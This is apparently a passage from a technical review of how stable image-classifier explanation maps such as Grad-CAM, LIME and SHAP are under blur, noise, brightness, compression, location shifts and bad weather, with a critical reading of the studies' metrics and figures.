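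They also replaced RBO with two ordinary rank correlations, which ranked the methods in nearly the same order. They attribute this to $p=0.9$ giving nearly equal weight to all the superpixels, but with 120 superpixels the first ten still carry about 86% of the weight. The agreement suggests that the ranking of methods depends little on the choice of similarity score. The constant map remains a problem, because it scores 0.5 with all three.

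A simple repair is to rescale the AUC so that chance counts as zero:

$$\text{RM}'=\text{median}(\text{RBO})\times(2\,\text{AUC}-1).$$

The constant map then scores 0. A method with a median RBO of 0.7 and an AUC of 0.6 drops from 0.42 on the original metric to 0.14. Publishing the two factors separately would be better still, because a product of 0.40 could come from an RBO of 0.8 and an AUC of 0.5 or from the reverse, and only the map with the higher AUC responds to the network.

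The repaired score and COSE both rely on the label, so both would penalise Grad-CAM for its correct change in the fog example. Checking whether a particular change was justified still requires the deletion test or a comparison of the network's activations.

| Question | Suitable score | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Has the pattern changed, apart from its strength? | Pearson correlation | Align the images first |
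| Has a region gained or lost evidence? | Difference between the unscaled scores | Use the same method, baseline and network |
| Would a reader see the same regions highlighted? | Top-$k$ overlap or RBO | Fix $k$ or $p$ in advance; report ties, cut-off and chance level |
| Did the map change more than the network did? | Ratio to the change in output or representation | Avoid relative changes when scores are near zero |
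| Is the map steady when the output is nearly the same? | OSR | Normalise the maps; check for a change of evidence |
| Does the map change when the label changes? | COSE, or the 2025 metric with a rescaled AUC | Report both parts; include constant and brightness maps |
| Do the same regions affect the output and the map? | SenC | Correct for how often each region is visible |

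## Results for blur, noise, brightness and compression

Researchers test noise, blur and compression more than any other sensor change, because a few lines of code can add them to any photograph. When these changes are mild, the explanation map should stay nearly the same, so a large change in the map is stronger evidence of a fault in the explanation method than it would be if the scene had changed from day to night. All the studies below edited finished images rather than changing the settings of a real camera.

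### Tests from 2018 to 2023

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took an image of a handwritten digit, added weak random noise to three copies, and explained all four versions. The network gave the digit almost the same probability each time, but the explanation maps differed considerably. The largest changes were in LIME and in occlusion, a method that covers one patch at a time and records how much the output falls.

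Their other well-known example is weaker evidence about cameras. A ResNet gave the label "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for one photograph and 0.7307 for a nearly identical copy, yet the plain-gradient maps for the two images looked very different. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that copy by searching for the alteration that changed the map most. Random noise of the same size would probably have changed it less. They ran the search on only a few photographs because it was slow.

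The LIME result also needs to be compared with repeat runs on an unchanged image. Lindl and colleagues measured a Kendall's W of 0.889 over ten LIME runs, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.88 between any two runs. Two variants that fill the hidden superpixels with generated content had W values of 0.852 and 0.723, or average correlations of about 0.84 and 0.69. If the LIME rankings for a clean and a noisy photograph correlate at 0.85, the noise may therefore have had almost no effect. For the less repeatable variant, even a correlation of 0.70 would be typical of repeat runs on the same image.

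Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot (2022), in *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI*, tested Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 with 50 photographs of everyday scenes. They made 2,000 distorted copies for each of four disturbances: noise, blur, a uniform brightness shift and a change of perspective. They compared Grad-CAM with FEM and MLFEM, two methods from their own group that build a map from unusually strong activations. They scored each method by dividing the change in its map by the change in the image.

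As the maximum noise rose in equal steps from 25 to 200 brightness levels, this ratio for Grad-CAM changed by 36%, 30%, 14%, 17%, 15%, 8% and 10% on images that kept their label. The growing denominator explains most of the levelling-off, which Zhukov and colleagues take as a sign of stability. If a map changed at the weakest noise and then never again, the ratio would still fall by 50%, 33%, 25%, 20%, 17%, 14% and 12.5%, because the image kept moving further from the original. If every published change was a fall, the change in the Grad-CAM map grew by a factor of at most 1.8 while the noise grew eightfold. Most of the change had therefore already happened at the weakest noise, which is not the same as the map being stable.

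They also compared the maps with gaze data, which records where people looked in each picture. For Grad-CAM under noise, the ratio correlated at 0.55 and 0.75 with two measures of how well the map matched human attention. They conclude from such results that the ratio can replace gaze data when none is available. But a high ratio means an unstable map, so a positive correlation would imply that unstable maps match human attention better. More likely, the ratio and the match both fell as the noise increased.

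Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, ran a larger and better controlled test. They used 391 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly, and changed each one in small steps over a range of brightness, hue, saturation or rotation. At every step they recorded the probability of the correct label and the Pearson correlation between the new explanation map and the original. For rotation, they rotated the original map before comparing the two. The score is the area under the correlation curve divided by the area under the probability curve, so a value below 1 means the map was less stable than the prediction.

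| Method | Brightness | Hue | Saturation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.354 | 0.127 |
| Input × gradients | 0.330 | 0.443 | 0.343 | 0.126 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.478 | 0.636 | 0.546 | 0.209 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, best version | 0.923 | 1.053 | 1.038 | 0.796 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.005 | 1.028 | 0.994 | 0.819 |

Tětková and Hansen chose the ranges so that the probability fell by about 10% at one end. The score's denominator is therefore close to 1, and a score of 0.468 means that the maps correlated with the original at roughly 0.45 on average. The maps changed a lot even though the disturbance hardly affected the prediction.

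In the second row, multiplying the gradient by the pixel value makes almost no difference to the score under changes of hue, saturation or rotation, but lowers it from 0.468 to 0.330 under changes of brightness. The paper doesn't discuss this difference, but we would expect it from the baseline effect described earlier, because the method effectively compares each pixel with a fixed zero. Integrated gradients also depend on a baseline, and they too do worse under changes of brightness than under changes of hue or saturation.

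Training on a wider range of altered images did not make the explanations more stable. Tětková and Hansen compared two ResNet-50s, one trained with only random cropping, flipping and erasing, and the other with a wide range of additional alterations. The two networks' brightness scores were nearly the same for every method. One reason may be that this kind of training rewards a network for keeping its label but does not constrain its gradients. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) added a training term that targets the attributions themselves. A stability score for mirrored images rose from 0.14 to 0.27 on one vision transformer and from 0.15 to 0.23 on a larger one, while accuracy fell slightly.

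Tětková and Hansen did not test LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM. Their results for integrated gradients are only indirectly relevant to SHAP, because some fast versions of SHAP average integrated gradients over many baselines.

### Steady maps that ignore the network

Guided Backprop has the best brightness score in the table, but the score is probably misleading. The method passes a gradient back through the network and sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. Tětková and Hansen cite a proof by Nie, Zhang and Patel that the result is largely a partial reconstruction of the input image and depends little on the network. Such a map mostly shows edges. Adding a constant to every pixel doesn't move the edges, and rotating the image rotates them with it, so an edge detector that doesn't use the network would also do well in every column.

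The deletion test, which blackened up to 20% of the image, supports this suspicion, because Guided Backprop did poorly compared with the other methods. All three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output score back layer by layer, were highly stable and also did well on this test, so their stability is more believable.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a more direct check. It replaces the trained weights with random numbers, usually starting at the output and working back, and compares the new map with the old one. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same after the replacement cannot be showing what the trained network learned.

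*FedXCrop* (2026) randomised the layers of a network that recognises crop diseases, starting with the last, and compared the explanations with the originals on 40 photographs of apple leaves. Grad-CAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the originals after the final classifying layer was randomised, and between 0.15 and 0.18 once the middle and early layers were too. For SmoothGrad, the correlation was 0.75 after the classifying layer was randomised, 0.81 after the last block of features was added, and 0.32 after the next layers back were included.

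These figures provide a reference level for stability tests. If SmoothGrad maps correlate at 0.8 before and after compression, that is no higher than their correlation when the classifier's learned weights are replaced with random ones. A correlation of 0.8 would be much more meaningful for Grad-CAM. *AgroVisNet* (2026), another study of plant diseases, likewise found that Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform when the last part of the network was random. A study of sensor changes could run the same check on its own network with little extra work.

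### Grad-CAM and its relatives under eight disturbances

Sarkar and colleagues ran the broadest test of the Grad-CAM family in 2025. They used four networks and 1,000 images from each of five datasets (pets, cats and dogs, ImageNet, skin lesions and everyday objects). The disturbances were five kinds of noise and blur, JPEG compression, motion blur and deliberate attacks. Their score, discussed in the previous section, is the median RBO times the AUC, and a constant map scores higher on it than every method in their main tables. The ranges below are for ImageNet and cover all eight disturbances.

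| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.411–0.421 | 0.450–0.472 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.364–0.378 | 0.391–0.420 |
| HiResCAM | 0.332–0.347 | 0.350–0.372 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.224–0.239 | 0.246–0.264 |
| EigenCAM | 0.211–0.220 | 0.229–0.241 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.203–0.229 | 0.225–0.252 |

Taken at face value, the scores depend far more on the explanation method than on the type of disturbance. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's score varies by 0.014 across the eight disturbances, while the best and worst methods are about 0.2 apart. Grad-CAM scores lowest under the deliberate attacks, and without them its scores range from 0.368 to 0.378. Scores for the vision transformer have wider margins, up to ±0.09 compared with ±0.06 for ResNet-50. Sarkar and colleagues interpret this as reduced stability, although the transformer's average scores are higher for all six methods.

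The ranking of methods has a serious problem, however. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM differ only in how they combine the gradient $g^k_{ij}$ with the activation $A^k_{ij}$ of channel $k$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, and XGrad-CAM averages the gradient with more weight where the activation is strong. Sarkar and colleagues took their maps from the last convolutional block of ResNet-50. Only channel averages and one linear layer follow that block, so the gradient has the same value $g^k$ at every position. All three methods then give

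$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k g^k A^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

The three maps should be identical and have identical scores, but the published scores for Gaussian noise are 0.374, 0.344 and 0.236. By the same argument, the scores for InceptionV3 should be identical, but they are 0.382, 0.351 and 0.245. The methods as defined cannot produce these gaps, which make up most of the difference in score between the best and worst methods in the table.

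The results for different strengths of disturbance are also hard to accept. Scores for medium and high severity are identical to three decimal places for every method and every disturbance, even though JPEG quality drops from 50 to 10 between those levels. The weakest motion blur and the weakest Gaussian blur both leave the image unchanged, because the first uses a kernel one pixel wide and the second has a standard deviation of 0.1 pixels, which gives each neighbouring pixel a weight of about $10^{-22}$. Grad-CAM therefore produces the same map, no label changes, and the second factor of the score is undefined. Yet the paper reports Grad-CAM scores of 0.384 and 0.388 for these two cases.

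I would therefore not choose a method based on these numbers until someone has rerun the experiment, which should be possible because Sarkar and colleagues published their code. I trust their observation about EigenCAM more, because that method ignores the label by design. In the published examples, its maps look almost the same whether or not the disturbance changed the predicted class.

### Medical images

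*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* is a preprint by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues from the University of Genoa and Ca' Foscari University in Venice. They tested eight explanation methods on four convolutional networks and two on four vision transformers, using skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. They disturbed the images with reduced contrast, JPEG compression and *speckle*, a grainy noise. They did not test LIME or SHAP.

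They scored the maps with SSIM, plain distance, and a new measure, $\rho$. To compute $\rho$, they average each map over 3-by-3 neighbourhoods, rescale it to sum to 1, and subtract the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two maps from 1. The resulting $\rho$ is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. Each cell below gives $\rho$ and then SSIM for the skin photographs on ResNet-50.

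| Method | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.77 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.61 | 0.75 / 0.61 |
| Plain gradients | 0.82 / 0.36 | 0.76 / 0.25 | 0.74 / 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.22 | 0.61 / 0.23 |
| *Accuracy of the network* | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

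The contrast column gives the clearest evidence because accuracy barely moved from its original 0.91. Grad-CAM maps stayed similar, while maps of plain gradients had an SSIM of only 0.36. The other two columns are harder to interpret because the network's prediction changed for some images, and some of those maps should have changed too. Repetto and colleagues scored all the test images and do not report separate results for those that kept their label. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell by 14 points, so the prediction changed for at least 14% of the photographs. With speckle, it changed for at least 30% of the chest X-rays.

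Under JPEG compression, plain gradients look about as stable as Grad-CAM by $\rho$ (0.76 and 0.74) but about a third as stable by SSIM (0.25 and 0.71). This is partly because $\rho$ tends to be high for maps that spread their scores widely across the image. If every cell of two unrelated maps is 1 or 2 at random after the averaging step, their correlation is about 0 but their $\rho$ is about 0.96. Plain distance misleads in the other direction because it makes maps with little total brightness look more stable. By that measure, SmoothGrad does much better than Grad-CAM++ under JPEG compression (9.6 against 25.9, where lower is better).

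Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the most robust method overall for convolutional networks, but much of the change they measured may come from the method's own randomness. SmoothGrad adds random noise to its copies of the image, so two runs on the same untouched photograph would also differ. Its scores are nearly the same under all three disturbances, although two of them hurt the network far more than the third. Its scores under a deliberate attack on the map, 0.78 and 0.62, are almost the same as those under the disturbances. The scores are similarly flat for ResNet-50 on the chest X-rays, though they vary more on some other networks. If randomness explains much of the change, the disturbances themselves had little effect. Running SmoothGrad twice on the clean photographs would show whether this is so. Even if SmoothGrad is more stable than the table shows, its result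 in *FedXCrop* leaves open how much the map depends on the classifier.

Stability also depended on the network. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, was the most accurate of the four convolutional networks on the skin photographs under lower contrast and JPEG compression, and tied for first under speckle. But its Grad-CAM maps were the least stable, with $\rho$ at 0.68, 0.54 and 0.47. Its maps were also the least stable on the retinal scans and the X-rays. A network that is robust to noise doesn't necessarily have stable maps, so an engineer who switches to a more robust network should test the maps again.

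Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) ran the most relevant recent test of SHAP in *Beyond Accuracy*. They trained four networks to find malaria parasites in images of blood cells, and explained the networks' predictions with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and Score-CAM. Score-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each activation map by running the network on an image masked with that map. The researchers then applied six levels each of noise, blur, and pixels randomly turned black or white.

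None of the four methods was robust. The maps became unreliable at noise levels that are plausible in a clinic, even where the predictions were still accurate. The networks' confidence also fell sooner than their accuracy, and Kanamugire and Djoumessi suggest sending an image to a person when confidence drops. Tracking confidence would also help to interpret the maps, because exact SHAP values have to change when the output falls. Some of the instability in SHAP may therefore be a correct response to lost confidence. Random sampling in Gradient SHAP may account for some of the rest.

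### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures raise the same issue, because people usually see only the answer. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 such models and corrupted the pictures in 19 ways at five strengths. A model could keep its answer while its probabilities for the options shifted. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because some wrong answers happened to become right.

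Sui and colleagues measured answers rather than attributions, but their result affects which images to use in a test of attributions. A test that kept only images whose answer was unchanged would still include many for which the model's support for that answer had weakened. It would be better to match the probabilities of all the options.

Evidence on the maps themselves comes mainly from deliberate attacks. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) altered images to move the regions highlighted in explanations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The maps moved for all four explanation methods tested. This result doesn't establish how far ordinary noise or compression would move them.

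### Comparing the studies

Despite their different scores, the studies all find that maps usually change more than predictions do, partly because of how people measure predictions. A label changes only when another class overtakes it, and a probability near 1 hardly changes even when the network has lost much of its evidence. With two classes, if the gap between their raw scores falls from 10 to 5, the probability drops only from 0.99995 to 0.993. A large change in the map could be correct in that case. It would be fairer to compare maps with the raw class score than with accuracy, but none of the studies of blur, noise and brightness above reports that comparison.

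Maps built from gradients at single pixels also tend to be less stable than coarse maps built from activations. Repetto and colleagues found this for contrast, compression and speckle when they scored the maps by SSIM, and the low scores that Tětková and Hansen report for plain and integrated gradients are consistent with it. LIME is the exception, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found its maps among the least stable even though its regions are coarse.

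Grad-CAM++ was more stable than Grad-CAM in both studies that compared them. A plausible reason is that Grad-CAM adds up channels that count for a class and channels that count against it, whereas Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients. Suppose two channels contribute 5 and −4 at some position, giving a Grad-CAM value of 1. If noise strengthens the first by 5% and weakens the second by 5%, the sum rises to 1.45, a change of 45%, while the positive part alone changes by only 5%. However, Grad-CAM++ gets some of this stability by leaving out the evidence against the class, which the network also used.

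The numbers can't be pooled because even disturbances with the same name, such as Gaussian noise or blur, differ widely in strength between studies.

| Study | Noise, standard deviation (pixel scale 0 to 1) | Blur | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | 0.02–0.10 | Standard deviation 0.1–0.5 pixels | Rank overlap × prediction of label change |
| Zhukov and colleagues | 0.05–0.39 (nominal) | Standard deviation 1.25–6 pixels | Change in map ÷ change in image |
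| Kanamugire and Djoumessi | 0.02–0.50 | Kernel 3–21 pixels wide | Rank correlation |

The strongest blur in the first row is less than half as wide as the weakest in the second, a difference that the phrase "robust to blur" does not convey. The two studies share at least one noise setting, a standard deviation of 0.10, which Sarkar and colleagues call high but which is only the third of six levels for Kanamugire and Djoumessi. Both studies also include Grad-CAM. Running each study's networks at that noise setting, with the same score and a repeat run on the clean images, would give the first directly comparable pair of results.

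## Results for daylight, colour shift and new locations

Tests of noise and blur compare two versions of the same picture. When a wildlife camera moves to a new valley, there is no second version, because the animals, plants, light and viewing angle all differ. Researchers can then check whether the new explanation maps still reflect what the network uses, as Li and colleagues did with camera-trap photographs, or make artificial pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did by blurring pictures, changing their colours and darkening them. Both groups also trained networks to produce steadier maps, but it isn't obvious whether this training fixes the network or only its maps.

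### Camera traps at new locations

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on three of the four camera-trap locations (numbered 38, 43, 46 and 100) and tested it on the fourth, repeating this so that each location was the test location once. They scored the Grad-CAM maps with the *insertion test*, which is the deletion test in reverse. It starts with a blurred copy of the photograph, restores the sharp pixels in order from highest-scored to lowest, and averages the network's output for the correct label over these steps. A higher score is better because it means the top-ranked pixels were enough to recover the output.

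They compared ordinary training with two methods designed for distribution shift. GroupDRO gives extra weight to the training location where the network performs worst. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) favours features for which the same final classifier works best at every training location.

| Training | Familiar locations | New locations | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.778 | 0.584 | 0.194 |
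| GroupDRO | 0.742 | 0.597 | 0.145 |
| IRM | 0.612 | 0.520 | 0.092 |

Li and colleagues conclude from example maps that the two specialised methods, GroupDRO and IRM, are even worse than ordinary training at keeping explanations robust. The scores only partly support this. GroupDRO scores slightly higher than ordinary training at new locations, and both methods' scores fall less than ordinary training's. But GroupDRO leads only because of Location 100, where it scores 0.678 against 0.517. At the other three locations it averages 0.570, while ordinary training averages 0.606. IRM's small fall is also weak evidence in its favour, since its maps score worst both before and after the move. Scores fall under all three kinds of training, but I wouldn't rank the three on differences this small.

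The reason the scores fall is less clear. The paper's explanation is that the networks learned associations specific to the training locations, such as tree branches. Some example maps support this. At Location 46, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP also assign much of their credit to branches and ground, so the pattern isn't limited to Grad-CAM. However, reliance on background can't by itself explain a lower score. If the network relied on the branches and the map highlighted them, restoring them first would quickly restore the output and keep the insertion score high.

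Grad-CAM may have become less faithful, or the evidence may be more spread out. Suppose the network uses only the animal, which fills 10% of the picture, and each restored pixel of it brings back an equal share of the output. A perfect map then scores 0.95. If the network at a new location also uses branches that fill another 30%, and every pixel of the animal and branches contributes equally, a perfect map scores only 0.80. An engineer could distinguish the two cases by searching for a better ranking of the same patches. If another order restores the output much sooner, Grad-CAM missed evidence that the network was using. Scoring the correctly labelled photographs separately would also help, because accuracy at the new locations was below 50%.

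The same paper also reports a result outside photography, for a network that predicted how built-up each patch of land was from data on population, terrain and past building. Li and colleagues held out each of nine world regions in turn and compared the network's gradients with those of a model that experts had checked. The average cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, fell from 0.535 in familiar regions to −0.113 in new ones. It varied widely by region, from 0.855 in Oceania to −0.856 in Russia.

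### Training on blended photographs

Li and colleagues propose a remedy that requires training photographs sorted by location, but not pictures of the same scene in two conditions.

1. Pick two photographs $x$ and $x'$ that show the same species at different locations.
2. Blend them pixel by pixel into $\tau x+(1-\tau)x'$, where $\tau$ is a random share between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the Grad-CAM map of each photograph, and blend the two maps with the same $\tau$.
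4. Compute the map of the blended photograph, and penalise the network if it differs from the blended maps.

With $g$ for the map and $\ell$ for the usual error on the labels, the network minimises

$$\ell+\lambda\,D\bigl[g(\tau x+(1-\tau)x'),\ \tau g(x)+(1-\tau)g(x')\bigr]+\gamma\bigl(\lVert g(x)\rVert_1+\lVert g(x')\rVert_1\bigr).$$

$D$ is a distance between maps, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each penalty. The last term sums all the values in the two maps, which discourages diffuse maps. Without it, the network could satisfy the second term by spreading credit evenly over every picture. With the published settings, about two-thirds of the blends are at least 90% one photograph.

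With the new method, average accuracy at new locations rose from 46.1% to 53.0%, though the 46.1% comes from an earlier benchmark paper and was not rerun for comparison. The gain was 14.3 points at Location 100 but only 0.2 at Location 43. The insertion score rose from 0.584 to 0.644, which recovers a little under a third of what ordinary training lost at a new location.

The consistency term doesn't require the network to use the animal. A network that used branches at one location and bare ground at another could satisfy it, as long as the map of a blend equals the blend of the maps. The term may help mainly by making the network respond more evenly as one photograph fades into another. Blending alone doesn't seem to be enough, since ordinary *mixup*, which blends random pairs of pictures without any penalty on maps, reached 47.9% accuracy and an insertion score of only 0.486. The comparison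 lacks a network trained on the same cross-location blends without the map penalty.

Li and colleagues also removed each penalty in turn, this time with photographs of everyday objects from four collections. With only the penalty on diffuse maps, the measured inconsistency between maps fell to 0.364 of its value under ordinary training, the lowest of any version, but accuracy dropped from 74.6% to 71.2%. Inconsistency probably fell because the penalty shrinks the values in the maps, and two very faint maps always have similar values. The paper's headline figures for consistency are therefore weak evidence. They are also hard to reconcile with each other, because the full method's inconsistency on this test set is 0.229 in the main comparison and 0.773 in the ablation.

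CGC, a rival method, also trains networks to produce consistent maps. At the new camera-trap locations, it cut inconsistency to 0.387 times the level with ordinary training, but its insertion score was 0.298, about half that of ordinary training.

### Training on clean maps

Zhang and colleagues start from pairs that they make themselves. One network, trained on clean pictures, supplies a Grad-CAM map $\widetilde M$ for each of them. A second network receives an altered copy of the picture and learns to minimise

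$$L=L_y(y,\hat y)+\omega_M L_M(\widetilde M,\widehat M)+\omega_b L_b(b,\hat b).$$

$L_y$ is the error on the label. $L_M$ is the mean squared difference between the clean map and the second network's own map $\widehat M$. $L_b$ is the error in estimating $b$, the strength of the alteration. Estimating $b$ lets one network handle many strengths. Grad-CAM consists of differentiable steps, so it serves as extra layers in the network, and training adjusts the network's weights directly to reduce the mismatch between the maps.

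They score each map by its Pearson correlation with the clean map. They call this score faithfulness, but it measures similarity to the first network's map and doesn't test what the second network used.

The largest differences came from 44,902 wearable-camera pictures, for which the network had to name the wearer's activity. Fine-tuning on blurred pictures, with no penalty on the maps, improved map similarity by less than 44% over the original network, while training on the maps improved it by up to 229%. These gains are relative to a low starting point. A correlation of 0.20, for example, would rise to at most 0.29 with the first method and 0.66 with the second.

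Fine-tuning's poor result may come partly from the retraining itself rather than from blur. The target map comes from a different network, and a fine-tuned network can use different evidence even on a sharp picture. Elangovan and Ting found that fine-tuning alone considerably changed the maps of unaltered X-rays. The colour test is consistent with this. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the colour temperature of the wearable-camera pictures, the fine-tuned network was about as accurate as the original, but its maps were less like the clean ones than the original network's were. Running the fine-tuned network on the unshifted pictures would show how much of this difference came from the retraining.

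Shifting the colour temperature changed the maps less than blurring did. Orange shifts changed the maps more than blue ones, but the network isn't necessarily more sensitive to orange. The shifts started from overcast daylight at 6,600 kelvin, and from there, a shift towards orange changes the pixel values more than an equal shift towards blue.

For darkness, they used outdoor scenes photographed by fixed cameras at different times. The collection had very bright and very dark pictures but little in between, so they blended them:

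$$I=(1-\rho)\,I_{\text{day}}+\rho\,I_{\text{night}}.$$

As $\rho$ rose from 0 to 1, every network's maps moved away from the daytime ones, and the map-trained network's moved least. A half-and-half blend is a poor imitation of dusk because it contains both faint daytime shadows and lit street lamps. The choice of labels is a bigger problem. The task was to classify scenes as "snowy", "sunny" or "dawn or dusk", and the light itself is the evidence for "sunny" and "dawn or dusk". A map for "sunny" ought to change as the sun goes down, so the daytime map is a doubtful target.

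Zhang and colleagues also mention pilot tests with other alterations, without giving figures. Artificial snow, fog and frost changed the maps moderately. Noise and JPEG compression had small effects, and changes in brightness and contrast had very weak effects.

### What people made of the maps

In the first of two user studies, 32 people looked at ten sharp pictures, each divided into a 5-by-5 grid, and marked the cells that mattered most for the label. Zhang and colleagues correlated these choices with the networks' maps. When the original network produced maps from blurred pictures, the correlation was 21.3% to 43.7% of that for its maps from sharp pictures, depending on the strength of the blur. For the map-trained network, it was 69.4% to 79.0%.

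These figures describe hand-picked examples. The researchers chose pictures whose map looked right when the picture was sharp but highlighted something visibly irrelevant under strong blur. This was a fair way to test whether people notice a bad map, which was the aim, but the results can't be used to estimate how often blur produces one. People also marked what they would use to recognise a sharp picture, which may differ from what any network uses on a blurred one.

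The second study tested whether the maps helped people identify what was in a picture. It analysed 1,085 judgements by 155 people, who saw a picture at some level of blur with the network's label and one map, then estimated how likely each of ten labels was. Under weak blur, people chose the wrong label 18.2% of the time with the original network's map and 9.5% with the map-trained network's. However, the overall effect of map type on correctness did not meet the researchers' preset significance threshold of 0.001 (p = 0.043). Under strong blur, people chose the right label about 80% of the time whichever map they saw, although they rated the map-trained network's maps as more helpful. One participant thought that a misleading map made the blurred picture clearer, and only noticed that it marked the wrong place after seeing the sharp version.

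### Whether the training hides a change of evidence

In the earlier example, the map for the clean image highlights a fish, and the map for the blurred image highlights the man holding it. Suppose the blur has removed the fish's fins and scales, and the network now recognises the scene from the man's pose. The second map then correctly shows what the network relies on, which is a useful warning, but the map penalty trains the network not to produce that map. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could use this kind of training to make an unfair model look fair.

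In the method's defence, Grad-CAM still computes the map from the network's own activations and gradients, so training can change the map only by changing how the network processes the picture. Training on the maps also improved accuracy. On blurred pictures of ten kinds of everyday object, it improved performance by up to 2.33 times as much as fine-tuning did, which would be surprising if the training had only disguised the old evidence.

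I find this defence only partly convincing. In Inception v3, which they used for most of the tests, each cell of the map comes from the last convolutional layer and can receive information from almost the whole picture, so the network could recognise the man's pose, infer where the fish must be, and place its activity there. One participant reasoned similarly, trusting a map because it marked where someone would hold a French horn. A map can therefore highlight the fish even if the network gets most of its information from the man.

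The gain in accuracy doesn't show that the maps improved, because either can improve without the other. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays while ignoring everything outside the regions that experts had marked. Most of the sick patients in the training set had been X-rayed from one direction, and most of those in the test set from the other.

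| Training | AUC | Overlap of map with expert's region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on differences in hidden activity | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the region | 0.49 | 0.08 |

Here the AUC measures how well the network ranks sick patients above healthy ones, and 0.5 is again chance. The second network's AUC improved most, but its maps moved further from the marked regions. The third network had the best maps, but its AUC was no better than chance. In a similar test with enlarged hearts, both penalties improved the AUC and the maps, so the two can improve together. All the overlaps in the table are tiny, and the target was an expert's outline instead of a clean map. However, the ablation by Li and colleagues has a similar result. With the consistency penalty alone, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.1%, while the insertion score barely changed (0.758 before,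 0.756 after).

A deletion test on the blurred pictures would decide the question. This means hiding the fish, then hiding an equal area of the man instead, and recording how far the score for "fish" falls each time. The map-trained network's map is right if the score falls further when the fish is hidden, but if it falls further when the man is hidden, the map does not show what the network relies on. Repeating the test on the fine-tuned network would show whether the map penalty changed what the network relies on or only changed the map. The filling for the hidden areas needs the usual precautions, and a blurred patch from elsewhere in the picture is probably the least conspicuous choice.

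Zhang and colleagues compare maps with other maps and don't run such a test. Li and colleagues run a related one, the insertion test, which works on the picture itself. Their improvement from 0.584 to 0.644 is modest, but it is better evidence that the training did more than make the maps look cleaner.

### Object detectors and real weather

Researchers have published very few measurements of attributions in real fog, rain, snow or darkness. Nearly all the relevant work relies on judging a handful of attribution maps by eye, and most of it concerns *object detectors*, networks that draw a labelled box around each object they find.

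A detector returns many boxes, so a map has to explain one of them. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) introduced D-RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and checks how well the detector still finds the chosen box. It gives each masked picture a weight based on the similarity between the chosen detection $t$ and a detection $p$ that the network makes on the masked picture:

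$$s=\text{IoU}(B_p,B_t)\cdot O_p\cdot\frac{C_p\cdot C_t}{\lVert C_p\rVert\,\lVert C_t\rVert}.$$

The first factor is the overlap between the two boxes, $O_p$ is the detector's confidence that the new box contains any object, and the last factor compares the class scores. If the three factors are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the weight is 0.68. If fog halves the detector's confidence under every mask, all the weights halve and the map keeps its pattern. A heat map rescaled to its peak would therefore look unchanged, even though the detector might be close to missing the car.

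Grad-CAM is harder to apply. *A Comparative Study of YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 Performance in Underwater Vision Tasks* (2025) explains that Grad-CAM is designed for a single class score, whereas YOLO, a family of fast detectors, produces outputs for every cell of a grid. The resulting heat maps often highlight the background, and in this study they contradicted the detectors' accuracy scores. A YOLO heat map that spreads into the background in fog may therefore partly reflect which outputs the user chose to explain.

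Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, randomised the weights of three detectors and found that explanation quality depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. A good result in fog for one detector may therefore not carry over to another.

Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) come closest to a test in real conditions in *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*. They explained a YOLO-type detector on surveillance pictures taken in fog, in low light and at night, using D-RISE and their own method, D-CLOSE, which hides superpixels of five sizes. They describe the D-CLOSE maps as high in quality and stable in every case, and the D-RISE maps as noisier. But they had no clear-weather pictures of the same scenes for comparison, and they gave no score for this part of the study. A tidy map on a pedestrian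 at night also doesn't establish that the detector used the pedestrian.

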